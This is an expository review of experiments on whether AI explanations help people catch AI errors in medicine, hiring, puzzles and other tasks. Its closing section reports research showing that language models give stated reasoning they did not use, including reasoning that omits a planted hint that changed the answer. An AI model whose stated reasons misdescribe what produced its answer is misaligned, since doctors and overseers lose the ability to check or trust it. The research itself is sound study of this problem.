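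The text was persuasive partly because lay people could not easily fault it. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That described the photograph reasonably well, but many harmless moles are also uneven. When the AI was right, people trusted the text more than the other explanations, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

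The similar photographs had a different weakness. The software chose only photographs with the same label as its prediction, so if it predicted melanoma, people saw only melanomas and couldn't tell whether the mole looked just as much like several harmless ones.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary-care physicians, who had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. The bare prediction helped them most, raising the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by 25.8 points. The language-model text helped least, raising it by 17.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to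 form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the evidence for the physicians' resistance is weaker than it looks. Without AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong AI answers could hardly lower their accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried to address this by giving 320 medical students the same task, and found more "deferential" people among them. But their definition of deferential, being right only when the AI was right, would include a student who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer.

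The physicians may even have deferred to the AI too little. It was right in about 79% of their cases, but with its help their first choice was right in only about a third. Their top three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, so many physicians seem to have listed the AI's answer without ranking it first.

The text clearly helped physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the language-model text. This is useful on a ward even if accuracy stays the same, because a doctor who is unsure can ask for a second opinion.

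### Forgetting what the AI doesn't know

People should find it easiest to overrule an AI when they know something important that it doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning helps them do so. They asked 752 people to play hiring managers and decide which candidates to hire. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined the right decision:

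log odds of hiring = 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit + a constant

Personality fit mattered most. Each extra point multiplied the odds that the candidate was worth hiring by about 4.5, compared with 2.7 for education.

In the first 20 decisions, neither the participants nor the AI had information about personality fit. In the next 20, only the participants had it, and the researchers told them so. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. One group saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The other groups watched a short or long version of the AI's reasoning appear word by word.

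| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only the person knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy from the first 20 decisions to the next 20 | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups overruled the AI more often once they had extra knowledge. But people who saw the AI's reasoning overruled the AI less often than those who didn't, and their accuracy improved less. Long reasoning was no more persuasive than short reasoning, so the presence of reasons may have affected people more than the content did.

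The last row of the table probably overstates the harm. Chen and colleagues note that the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 decisions, when the AI was the better judge, so some of the smaller rise reflects a higher starting point. The agreement figures don't have this problem, and they show people moving towards an AI that they knew lacked the most important fact. A nurse who notices that a patient is pale is in a similar position when software explains at length why the recorded vital signs look normal. The nurse has more training than the participants had and may be harder to sway, but has to work out unaided that the software has no information about the patient's skin.

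### When two parts of the system agree

A system can also explain a verdict by showing its separate assessment of each type of information. A radiologist might see what the software concluded from the scan and what it concluded from the patient's history. If the two conflict, that could be a warning to look more closely. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable.

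The AI, GPT-5.1, assessed each car three times, once from its photographs, once from its specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some people also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

Accuracy was 61.8% with the combined verdict alone and 66.9% with separate verdicts and explanations. The signal-detection formulas show where the improvement came from:

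| | Combined verdict alone | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion, c | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The criterion moved considerably, but sensitivity hardly changed, and that small difference could be due to chance, since each group saw only 240 pieces of wrong advice in total. Over 1,000 cars, the fuller display would lead people to accept 72 more right verdicts and 21 more wrong ones. The fuller display is therefore better if every error does equal harm. The plain display is better if accepting a wrong verdict does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and in many medical decisions the ratio is well above that.

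Showing the two separate verdicts had most of its effect on cars where they agreed. For these cars, it raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

People seem to have treated agreement between the AI's separate verdicts as confirmation, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. In practice, too, two verdicts from the same model may share mistaken assumptions, and counting them as independent is the double counting that Kong and colleagues describe. People were also right to ignore the conflicts, because in this experiment those didn't predict errors either. The experiment does not show whether people would use a conflict that did predict mistakes, particularly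 if the screen explained what it meant.

### Fluent text and plain probabilities

A probability is much simpler than a written explanation and could be less likely to unduly persuade people. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, using puzzles like those in IQ tests, where a person chooses the missing piece of a pattern of shapes from eight options.

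In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same when they saw the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

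In another experiment, 100 students worked on ten puzzles with different kinds of help. The AI got six of the puzzles right. When it was wrong, students who read a fluent explanation by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw a probability for each option.

The evidence for numbers over words is weaker than it looks. Across the four kinds of AI help, the differences in how often students recovered from errors narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the paper's August 2026 revision weakened the claim and reports the gap without treating it as established. Each group had 20 students and four wrong answers per student, so the percentages represent 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80.

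The study's design is a bigger problem than the p-value. The probabilities came from a different AI, a network built for these puzzles, and the researchers chose each group's puzzles separately to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. The students who saw probabilities may therefore have been shown wrong answers that were easier to spot.

The probabilities contained useful information that people did not fully use. Cohen, Feng and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a simple rule that took the AI's answer when its most probable option was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students themselves.

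### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that so many explanations fail because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. A verifiable explanation lets someone check an answer with less effort than it takes to solve the problem from scratch. An accurate account of how the AI works may help an engineer debug it, but they think it seldom helps with the case at hand.

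The main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall.

Suppose someone has to find routes through 100 solvable mazes. The AI finds 70 correct routes, and the person alone would find 80. The person checks each of the AI's routes, accepts the 70 correct ones, misses the mistakes in three wrong ones, and tries the other 27 mazes without help. If they solve 80% of those, they end up with about 92 correct routes. The person and the AI together do better than either would alone (complementarity), even though the AI is less accurate than the person. The person also has to attempt only 27 mazes instead of 100.

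Even here, a drawn route can prove only that there is a way through. Nothing so simple can prove that no route exists, and if the drawn route crosses a wall, another one might still work.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five of them, which included maze solving and trivia questions, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three, people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and already knew how the studies had turned out.

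Mishra and colleagues' view conflicts with Rudin's emphasis on models whose calculations people can read. They cite an experiment in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors. But a readable model can help people do some checking, as when a doctor using the seizure score discovers that a "previous seizure" was only a fainting fit.

The clearest recent success comes from another of the experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues. They gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT law school test, with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten questions:

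| Help | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students both accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. Simply becoming more or less willing to accept answers could not have improved both. Students who read the explanations also did better than the AI, which scored 60%, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

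Fluent text therefore did well on logic questions and badly on shape puzzles. Cohen, Feng and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written problem, while a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The logic explanations may also have been easier to check, since a student can compare a claim about an argument with the argument on the page. The instructions to the AI may have mattered too. The researchers asked it to explain the best choice for the puzzles but to comment briefly on every option for the logic questions, which may have helped students see that another option was better. The experiments also used different AI models, so they cannot show which difference was responsible.

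In a 2024 paper in *NEJM AI*, Barnett, Rudin and colleagues tested an interpretable neural network that sorts brain recordings into six patterns, such as seizures. Like the bird-identifying networks from Rudin's group, it compares each new case with stored examples, and it shows those examples to the user. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without this help. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%.

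This is a large gain, and a trained reader can check the explanation by looking at two recordings and judging whether they match. But the trial compared help only with no help. No group saw the network's answer without the examples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the answer alone. In the brain-scan and shape-puzzle experiments, the answer alone produced nearly all of the gain.

### How often the system is right on cases like this

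Many verdicts, such as a prediction that a defendant will be rearrested next year, are impossible to check when the decision has to be made. People can still use information about when the system tends to be wrong, if that information is specific enough. In an experiment with 272 people, seeing the system's record on similar cases helped, but seeing its overall accuracy did not.

In signal detection terms, knowing an AI's overall accuracy can make people more or less willing to accept all of its advice, but it can't help them separate right advice from wrong, because the number is the same for every case. The AI's record on similar cases changes from one case to the next, so it could help them tell the difference.

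Suppose software reads 1,000 scans and makes 100 mistakes, 45 on the 900 ordinary scans and 55 on the 100 scans of patients with metal implants. A radiologist who sees "90% accurate" beside every scan has no reason to treat any of them differently. If the label on the implant scans instead reads "right on 45% of scans like this", the radiologist can concentrate on those 100 scans and find more than half of the mistakes there.

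Deciding which cases are similar is difficult. If the software bases its figure on only a dozen earlier patients, it may be badly off, and if it groups patients by age when the implant is what matters, the figure will mislead. A probability from the AI itself could serve the same purpose, but only if it falls when the AI is likely to be wrong. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why the probabilities helped so little.

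### What separates the successes from the failures

An explanation helps people catch errors if it looks different to them when the answer is wrong. The likelihood ratio applies here as it does to symptoms. Suppose that software is right 80% of the time, and a doctor finds its explanation convincing for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should raise the doctor's confidence in the answer only from 80% to 82%. If the doctor can check the explanation, and 95% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones survive the check, an answer that survives is 97% likely to be right.

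Most explanations that fail to help people catch wrong answers look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A language model can write a plausible paragraph for a wrong diagnosis, software can always find photographs that match its own label, and two verdicts from one model can be wrong in the same way. A route through a maze is different because a wrong route has to cross a wall somewhere.

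Whether an explanation helps someone catch a wrong answer depends on the reader as well as the software. A dermatologist can check "irregular border" against the photograph, but the phrase may only reassure the person with the mole. Experts can also miss errors from biased software if they have never learned to look for the signs of bias, as happened with the heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Before buying a system, a hospital could collect cases that the software gets wrong and test whether its own doctors can tell the explanations for those cases from explanations for right answers.

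## Whether evidence without a verdict works better than a verdict

If doctors cannot tell explanations of their software's right verdicts from explanations of its wrong ones, their hospital could stop showing them the verdicts. The software would still point out the relevant readings, and the doctors would reach their own conclusions. Experiments suggest that people over-rely on software less when it gives no verdict. But they also lose some of the benefit of good advice, and misleading evidence can still lead them to the wrong conclusion.

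### Nurses in intensive care

Morey and colleagues tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Depending on the case, they had no AI help, the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations highlighting the relevant readings, or both. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) adds that every screen included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, so people who saw a prediction could check it against the data.

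Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. A good rating is high for a patient who needed emergency care and low for one who did not. The researchers compared the AI's effect on these ratings with how well people separated the two groups of patients without the AI.

Suppose that without AI, nurses' average concern is 7 for emergency patients and 4 for stable patients, a gap of 3 points. If an accurate prediction raises concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8, judgement has improved by 1.8 ÷ 3, or 60%. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 4, judgement has worsened by 3 ÷ 3, or 100%, because the nurse is now no more worried about this patient than about a typical stable patient.

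The most accurate predictions improved people's judgement by 53–67%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by 96–120%. The second range means that the most misleading predictions shifted people's concern by about as much as the difference they would normally have seen between an emergency and a non-emergency, not that people got every case wrong.

Both ranges describe extremes, so a hospital can't use them to work out the average effect. As a rough guide, if software made only its best and worst predictions, with effects of +60% and −108%, the good predictions would have to make up at least 64% of the total for nurses to gain overall.

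Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said it "roundly overwhelmed" whatever effect the annotations had. This is strong evidence that showing the reasons beside a verdict does not make the verdict safe.

The result for annotations alone is harder for supporters of interpretable assistance to dismiss. Like the predictions, the annotations helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, though both effects were smaller. If leaving out the prediction halved both the gains and the losses, the AI would still have to be right 64% of the time to do any good. Above that level, predictions would help more than annotations. Below it, annotations would do less harm, but a plain chart would be better than either.

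A smaller effect can still be an advantage if most of the harm comes from large errors. A nurse whose concern falls from 7 to 5.5 may well check the patient again in ten minutes, while one whose concern falls to 4 may not. An average of the ratings would not show that difference.

The results also give little support for relying on a well-tested verdict. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses judged easily by themselves, so the two should have been able to make up for each other's mistakes. Instead, nurses who saw misleading predictions in those cases got them wrong, and they did not reliably recognise which predictions were right. Testing the algorithm alone would have revealed its weak cases, but not that its predictions would make nurses judge those cases worse.

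Most participants were students, and they judged past cases on a screen without being able to examine the patient. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but their study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to settle this for nurses. Miller recommends that evaluative AI set out the evidence for and against each possibility, but the annotations only highlighted relevant data.

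### Evidence for every option

Le and colleagues tested a version of evaluative AI on 302 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the weight of evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the price band it supported. A third saw the evidence for and against all three bands, with no recommendation.

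| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for a hidden recommendation | Evidence for all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and people get them by being confident only when they are right. The group with evidence for all three bands scored best and took no longer than the others. But someone who gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than any of the groups.

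The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favoured any design that made people less likely to follow it. Compared with the recommendation, evidence for all three bands reduced over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points and increased under-reliance by 6.6. If everyone who avoided the AI's wrong answer found the right one, showing the evidence would produce more right answers than the recommendation when the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because some of those people will have picked the other wrong band.

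Evidence without a recommendation seems to help only if people can tell which answer it supports. People who saw evidence without knowing which band it supported often ignored it and went back to the features of the house, which explains their high under-reliance. In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found that people made better decisions, and learned more, with an explanation and no recommendation. Le and colleagues suggest that the explanations in that experiment pointed more directly to the solution.

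In a follow-up experiment, 95 other people explained their choices. Two of the houses show that evidence for every option can help people see when the AI is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong. For one house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong. People noticed this, said they were unsure, and relied on what they knew about houses. For the other house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw the evidence for all three bands chose "medium", but the right answer was "high".

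### Does it beat no help at all?

Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so their experiment can't show whether any of the three designs was better than no AI. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included such a group. In that study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and part-time work. They could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. One group could use two buttons to open the evidence for and against, which comes closest to Miller's idea that the person should choose what to examine.

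| Help | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evidence on request had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.154). Each person judged only four cases, which makes individual scores very noisy. The AI scored 0.178, only a little better than the unaided group, so it had little to add. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that evaluative AI does harm, but it undermines any claim that the method reliably helps.

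Part of the problem was that only 63% of the participants with the two buttons opened both sides of the evidence for all four cases. When participants later described how they had decided, those with evidence on request mentioned an average of 1.6 of the individuals' characteristics, compared with 3.1 for those without AI. Kornowicz suspects that the participants with evidence on request had left some of the thinking to the software, a habit that evaluative AI is meant to discourage.

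### When the AI is good and when it is poor

*Beyond Recommender* helps reconcile these results because it varied the AI's accuracy. 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People alone were right about 80% of the time, and the AI was right either 90% or 65% of the time. Participants knew the AI's accuracy and gave their own answer before getting help.

The AI played one of three roles. The recommender gave its answer and highlighted the words for and against it. The analyser marked two plausible categories and highlighted the words for and against every category, without choosing one. The devil's advocate showed only evidence against the person's answer, even when the AI's own answer was the same.

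With the 90%-accurate AI, people were most accurate when it recommended an answer. With the 65%-accurate AI, they were most accurate with the analyser, although its lead over the recommender was not statistically significant. The analyser clearly reduced over-reliance on the weaker AI. The accuracy results fit the threshold of roughly 76% in the house-price data, but the tasks are so different that this agreement is weak evidence.

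The devil's advocate consistently reduced over-reliance, but it also made people doubt right answers, and participants were reluctant to use it again. A doctor who gets an objection to every diagnosis will soon learn that an objection is no sign of a mistake. *Beyond Recommender* suggests that software could instead give a recommendation when it is confident and an analysis when it isn't. That would help with houses like the one where the evidence was evenly balanced, but not with the one where all the evidence pointed the wrong way, because the AI would have been confident enough to recommend.

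### Whether people read the evidence

Evidence can only help people who look at it, and in earlier studies of AI answers with links to their sources, people clicked the links just 10–28% of the time. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence in the same window as the answer. They asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents that the AI had used, then decide whether to use its verdict or do more research.

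This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. They accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They still accepted wrong verdicts often, but they clearly had some ability to tell them from right ones.

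Everyone saw a verdict and could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped or whether the verdict did any harm. There is a hint in an early trial, where Warren and colleagues asked people to judge the claims themselves and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and limited each claim to five minutes to make participants pay attention to the AI's output. Lack of time on a busy ward might also push staff to pay more attention to the AI's output.

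Participants also seem to have used written explanations in place of some of the reading. Among those who had only a verdict and a certainty figure, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who also had an explanation. This suggests that adding one kind of help can reduce people's use of another, although the participants with explanations were not noticeably more likely to accept wrong verdicts.

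Doctors deciding on treatment rarely have a single claim to check. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied treatment decisions for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have to choose how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure, and guidelines leave much of this uncertain. The researchers observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while working through four difficult cases, three of them with AI help.

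The help consisted of eight cues, all based on the 100 earlier patients most similar to the current one. The cues included how the patient was unusual, the risk of a bad outcome, what other clinicians had done and a recommended plan. Some cues, for example, helped doctors resolve a contradiction in the case, and others led them to consider an alternative or prefer a particular plan. Doctors valued a cue when it added to what they knew and suited the decision they were making.

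Sivaraman and colleagues' cues also show that evidence can be hard to separate from a verdict. One screen let doctors select a treatment and see the risk for similar patients who had received it. A doctor who tried each treatment in turn could work out which one the software would recommend. The study examined how doctors reasoned, not whether they chose better treatments, so it can guide the design of a display but can't establish which display saves lives.

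### How accurate advice can end the search too early

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that accurate advice can make decisions worse even if the person reasons perfectly. Most other explanations of why advice does harm involve some mistake by the person, such as anchoring or double counting. Their model comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which gathering evidence takes effort and people stop when more evidence isn't worth the effort.

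The numbers in their main example describe a doctor who has to decide whether to give a treatment. We can apply them to 1,000 patients who look alike at first:

- 100 have a severe illness, and treating one of them is worth 3 points.
- 300 have a mild illness, and treating one of them is worth 1 point.
- 600 have a condition that the treatment makes worse, and treating one of them costs 3 points.

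Leaving a patient untreated is worth nothing either way. Without AI, the doctor examines patients further before deciding, because a wrong treatment is costly and the severe cases are worth finding. The doctor's tests are not perfect. Now suppose that the hospital installs an AI that identifies every severe case and never makes a mistake:

| | Patients | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
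| Severe | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Mild | 300 | 133 | 0 |
| Made worse by treatment | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total benefit in points** | | **364** | **300** |

With the AI, the doctor treats all the severe cases but none of the mild ones, and the total benefit to patients falls by 17.6%. The doctor knows from the AI that the other 900 patients are not severely ill. Treatment would harm twice as many of them as it would help, and each success is worth only 1 point. Further tests no longer seem worthwhile, so the doctor leaves all 900 untreated.

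The doctor has acted sensibly, given the effort involved. Without the AI, the extra examinations take effort equivalent to 244 points, leaving a net gain of 120. With the AI, the doctor makes no further effort and the net gain is 300. Whether the AI has done harm therefore depends on whose losses we count. The hospital as a whole may be better off if the doctor uses the saved time to treat other patients, but if the doctor merely finishes the list sooner, the patients with mild illness bear the loss.

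Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as a bleed or no bleed, advice never makes decisions worse on average, no matter how the person changes their search. With three or more, advice can make decisions worse by settling one distinction and leaving the person with too little reason to investigate another. Diagnosis usually involves more than two possibilities, so the guarantee has limited use in medicine.

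More informative advice isn't always safer, either. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice would make decisions worse, the AI can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. A perfect AI that identified all three groups in the example would earn the full 600 points, and the doctor wouldn't need to search. The AI in the table is informative enough that the doctor stops searching, but not enough to make up for what the search would have found.

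The model applies to any kind of advice, including highlighted evidence. Advice that is easier to interpret can even make decisions worse, because people who understand it quickly also stop looking sooner. Still, the example suggests that evidence could help. If the software also marked the readings that distinguish a mild illness from a condition the treatment would worsen, the doctor could tell those 900 patients apart with less effort and would have more reason to try.

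These results are mathematical and assume an ideal reasoner, and nobody has shown how often the effect occurs in hospitals. When Warren and colleagues added explanations, document reading fell, which looks like the same response, but it had no clear effect on the decisions. A hospital that looked only at final decisions about severe cases would conclude that the AI in the example was a complete success. Chen and colleagues recommend recording what people do after they receive advice, such as which tests they order and which records they open.

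### Showing the verdict later

Designers can also keep the verdict and change when it appears. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves for four products sold on Amazon. Whichever source people saw first anchored their opinion. Reviews could shift an opinion formed from the summary, but the summary could not shift an opinion formed from reviews. People often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

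Choosing a dog leash is not a high-stakes decision, and some of the summaries were designed to contradict the reviews. The result still suggests an easy change to medical software, which could show a patient's notes before the summary. Many products show the summary first, because its purpose is to save people from reading the notes.

A stricter approach is to ask for the person's own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways to make people think before they accept advice: showing the AI's answer only on request, and making people wait for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explained recommendations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Kornowicz notes that overall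 performance did not improve.

The reason may be that people who have committed to an answer also resist good advice. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who gave their own reading first made less use of an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Asking for the doctor's answer first tends to raise *w* and lower *r* in the accuracy formula, much as removing the verdict does, but it has the advantage of giving the hospital a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer.

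### Alerts about possible errors

An AI system can also stay silent unless it finds something wrong with the person's decision. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses such a tool, AI Consult, built on a model from OpenAI. The tool checks the clinician's notes and choices during the visit, but the clinician still makes the decision. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a possible one, and red for a serious one that the clinician has to look at before moving on.

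*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. This is more impressive than most of the laboratory results because the clinicians were treating real patients under ordinary time pressure.

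The physicians judged the visits from the clinicians' records, however, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make the same care look better. The study found no clear difference in whether patients felt better afterwards. It also compared the alerts only with no AI, so it can't show that alerts work better than a diagnosis at the start of the visit. But the other experiments give us reason to prefer a design like AI Consult's, in which the clinician forms a view first and the AI mostly influences visits where it disagrees.

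A chess program can recommend a move, or it can merely flag a position as critical and deserving of more thought. Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues compared these two signals in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, an experiment with skilled players. Both improved play, but the recommended moves helped only in the positions where players received them, and could lead players into situations they didn't know how to handle. The warnings also improved the moves that players made without any signal.

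Leela's weak partner had the same trouble with strong moves. A warning avoids this because the player chooses a move they understand. But it works only if the player can find a good move after some thought, as skilled chess players usually can. A junior doctor who is told only that a case is critical may spend ten more minutes on it and get no closer to the diagnosis.

### Narrowing the options

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested a design that removes bad options and lets the person choose among the rest. In their game, a player fights a spreading wildfire by choosing which burning square to deal with next. The AI scores every possible choice, and the player can choose only from those with scores close to the best.

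Suppose the AI scores four burning squares at 1.00, 0.94, 0.70 and 0. If the designers allow any choice within 0.10 of the best, the player can pick the first or the second. If they allow a difference of 0.30, the third becomes available too. At one extreme the AI makes every choice, and at the other the player has complete freedom. The researchers found the best setting by testing many values on players. (Their system also adds a little randomness to the scores, which makes this search easier.)

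In a study with 1,600 people, players with this help did about 30% better than players without it and over 2% better than the AI playing alone. The second margin is small but unusual. The AI was much better than unaided players, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that in such experiments, adding a person usually makes the result worse than the AI's alone. The players did not have to work out when to trust the AI, because the design fixed in advance how much freedom they had.

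The method works because players can't choose an option that the AI has removed, and this is also the main obstacle to using it in medicine. A doctor who believes that the patient has a disease that the software has removed must be able to say so, however low the software scores it. If the software only greys out unlikely diagnoses and still lets the doctor choose them, the doctor must again decide when to overrule it, and the results from the wildfire game no longer apply.

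## Whether the stated reasons and sources are real

Any design that shows people evidence, with or without a verdict, relies on that evidence being genuine. A nurse can check a highlighted reading against the chart at a glance. A language model's reasons and citations are harder to check, because they come in the same fluent prose as its answer.

Suppose a doctor asks a language model why an 80-year-old patient is confused. The model answers that the patient has a urinary infection, gives fever and cloudy urine as its reasons, and cites a guideline. This help can fail in three ways:

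- **The reasons did not produce the answer.** A nurse had already written "urine infection?" in the notes, and the model would have given the same answer without the fever.
- **The source does not support the claim.** The guideline exists, but it warns doctors not to diagnose an infection from cloudy urine.
- **The evidence is true but one-sided.** The patient started a new sedative two days ago, which could also explain the confusion, and the answer leaves this out.

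The doctor can find the second failure by reading the guideline and the third by checking the patient's record. Neither check would reveal the first, because the fever and the cloudy urine are real. Researchers have to experiment on the model to find out whether its stated reasons produced its answer.

### How a model can give reasons it did not use

A faithful explanation describes what produced the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. A readable, persuasive explanation can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

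This is likely because language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, and medical text is full of sentences in which a doctor names a diagnosis and then justifies it. A model can predict such sentences well by learning which findings doctors usually mention alongside pneumonia. This training doesn't compare the written reasons with the calculation inside the network. Training on human ratings doesn't either, because the raters see only the text.

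Anthropic researchers found a simple example in March 2025, when they traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another computed that its last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one, which is correct but isn't the method the network had used.

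Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This makes the reasoning more likely to be faithful, since the model computes its answer partly from the text it has already written. But the answer can also be influenced by things the model didn't write down.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for this by changing the answer themselves and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the cause. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used the following procedure:

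1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to another option, say C. One hint stated that a Stanford professor favoured C, and another hid the answer in data attached to the question.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to C. Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused the switch.
4. Read the reasoning to see whether it mentions using the hint.

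The researchers also allowed for switches that would have happened by chance. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options, the model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to each of the two remaining options twice. Then about two of the 30 switches probably happened by chance, which leaves 28 due to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint seven times, the score is 7 out of 28, or 25%.

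That was in fact the average score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

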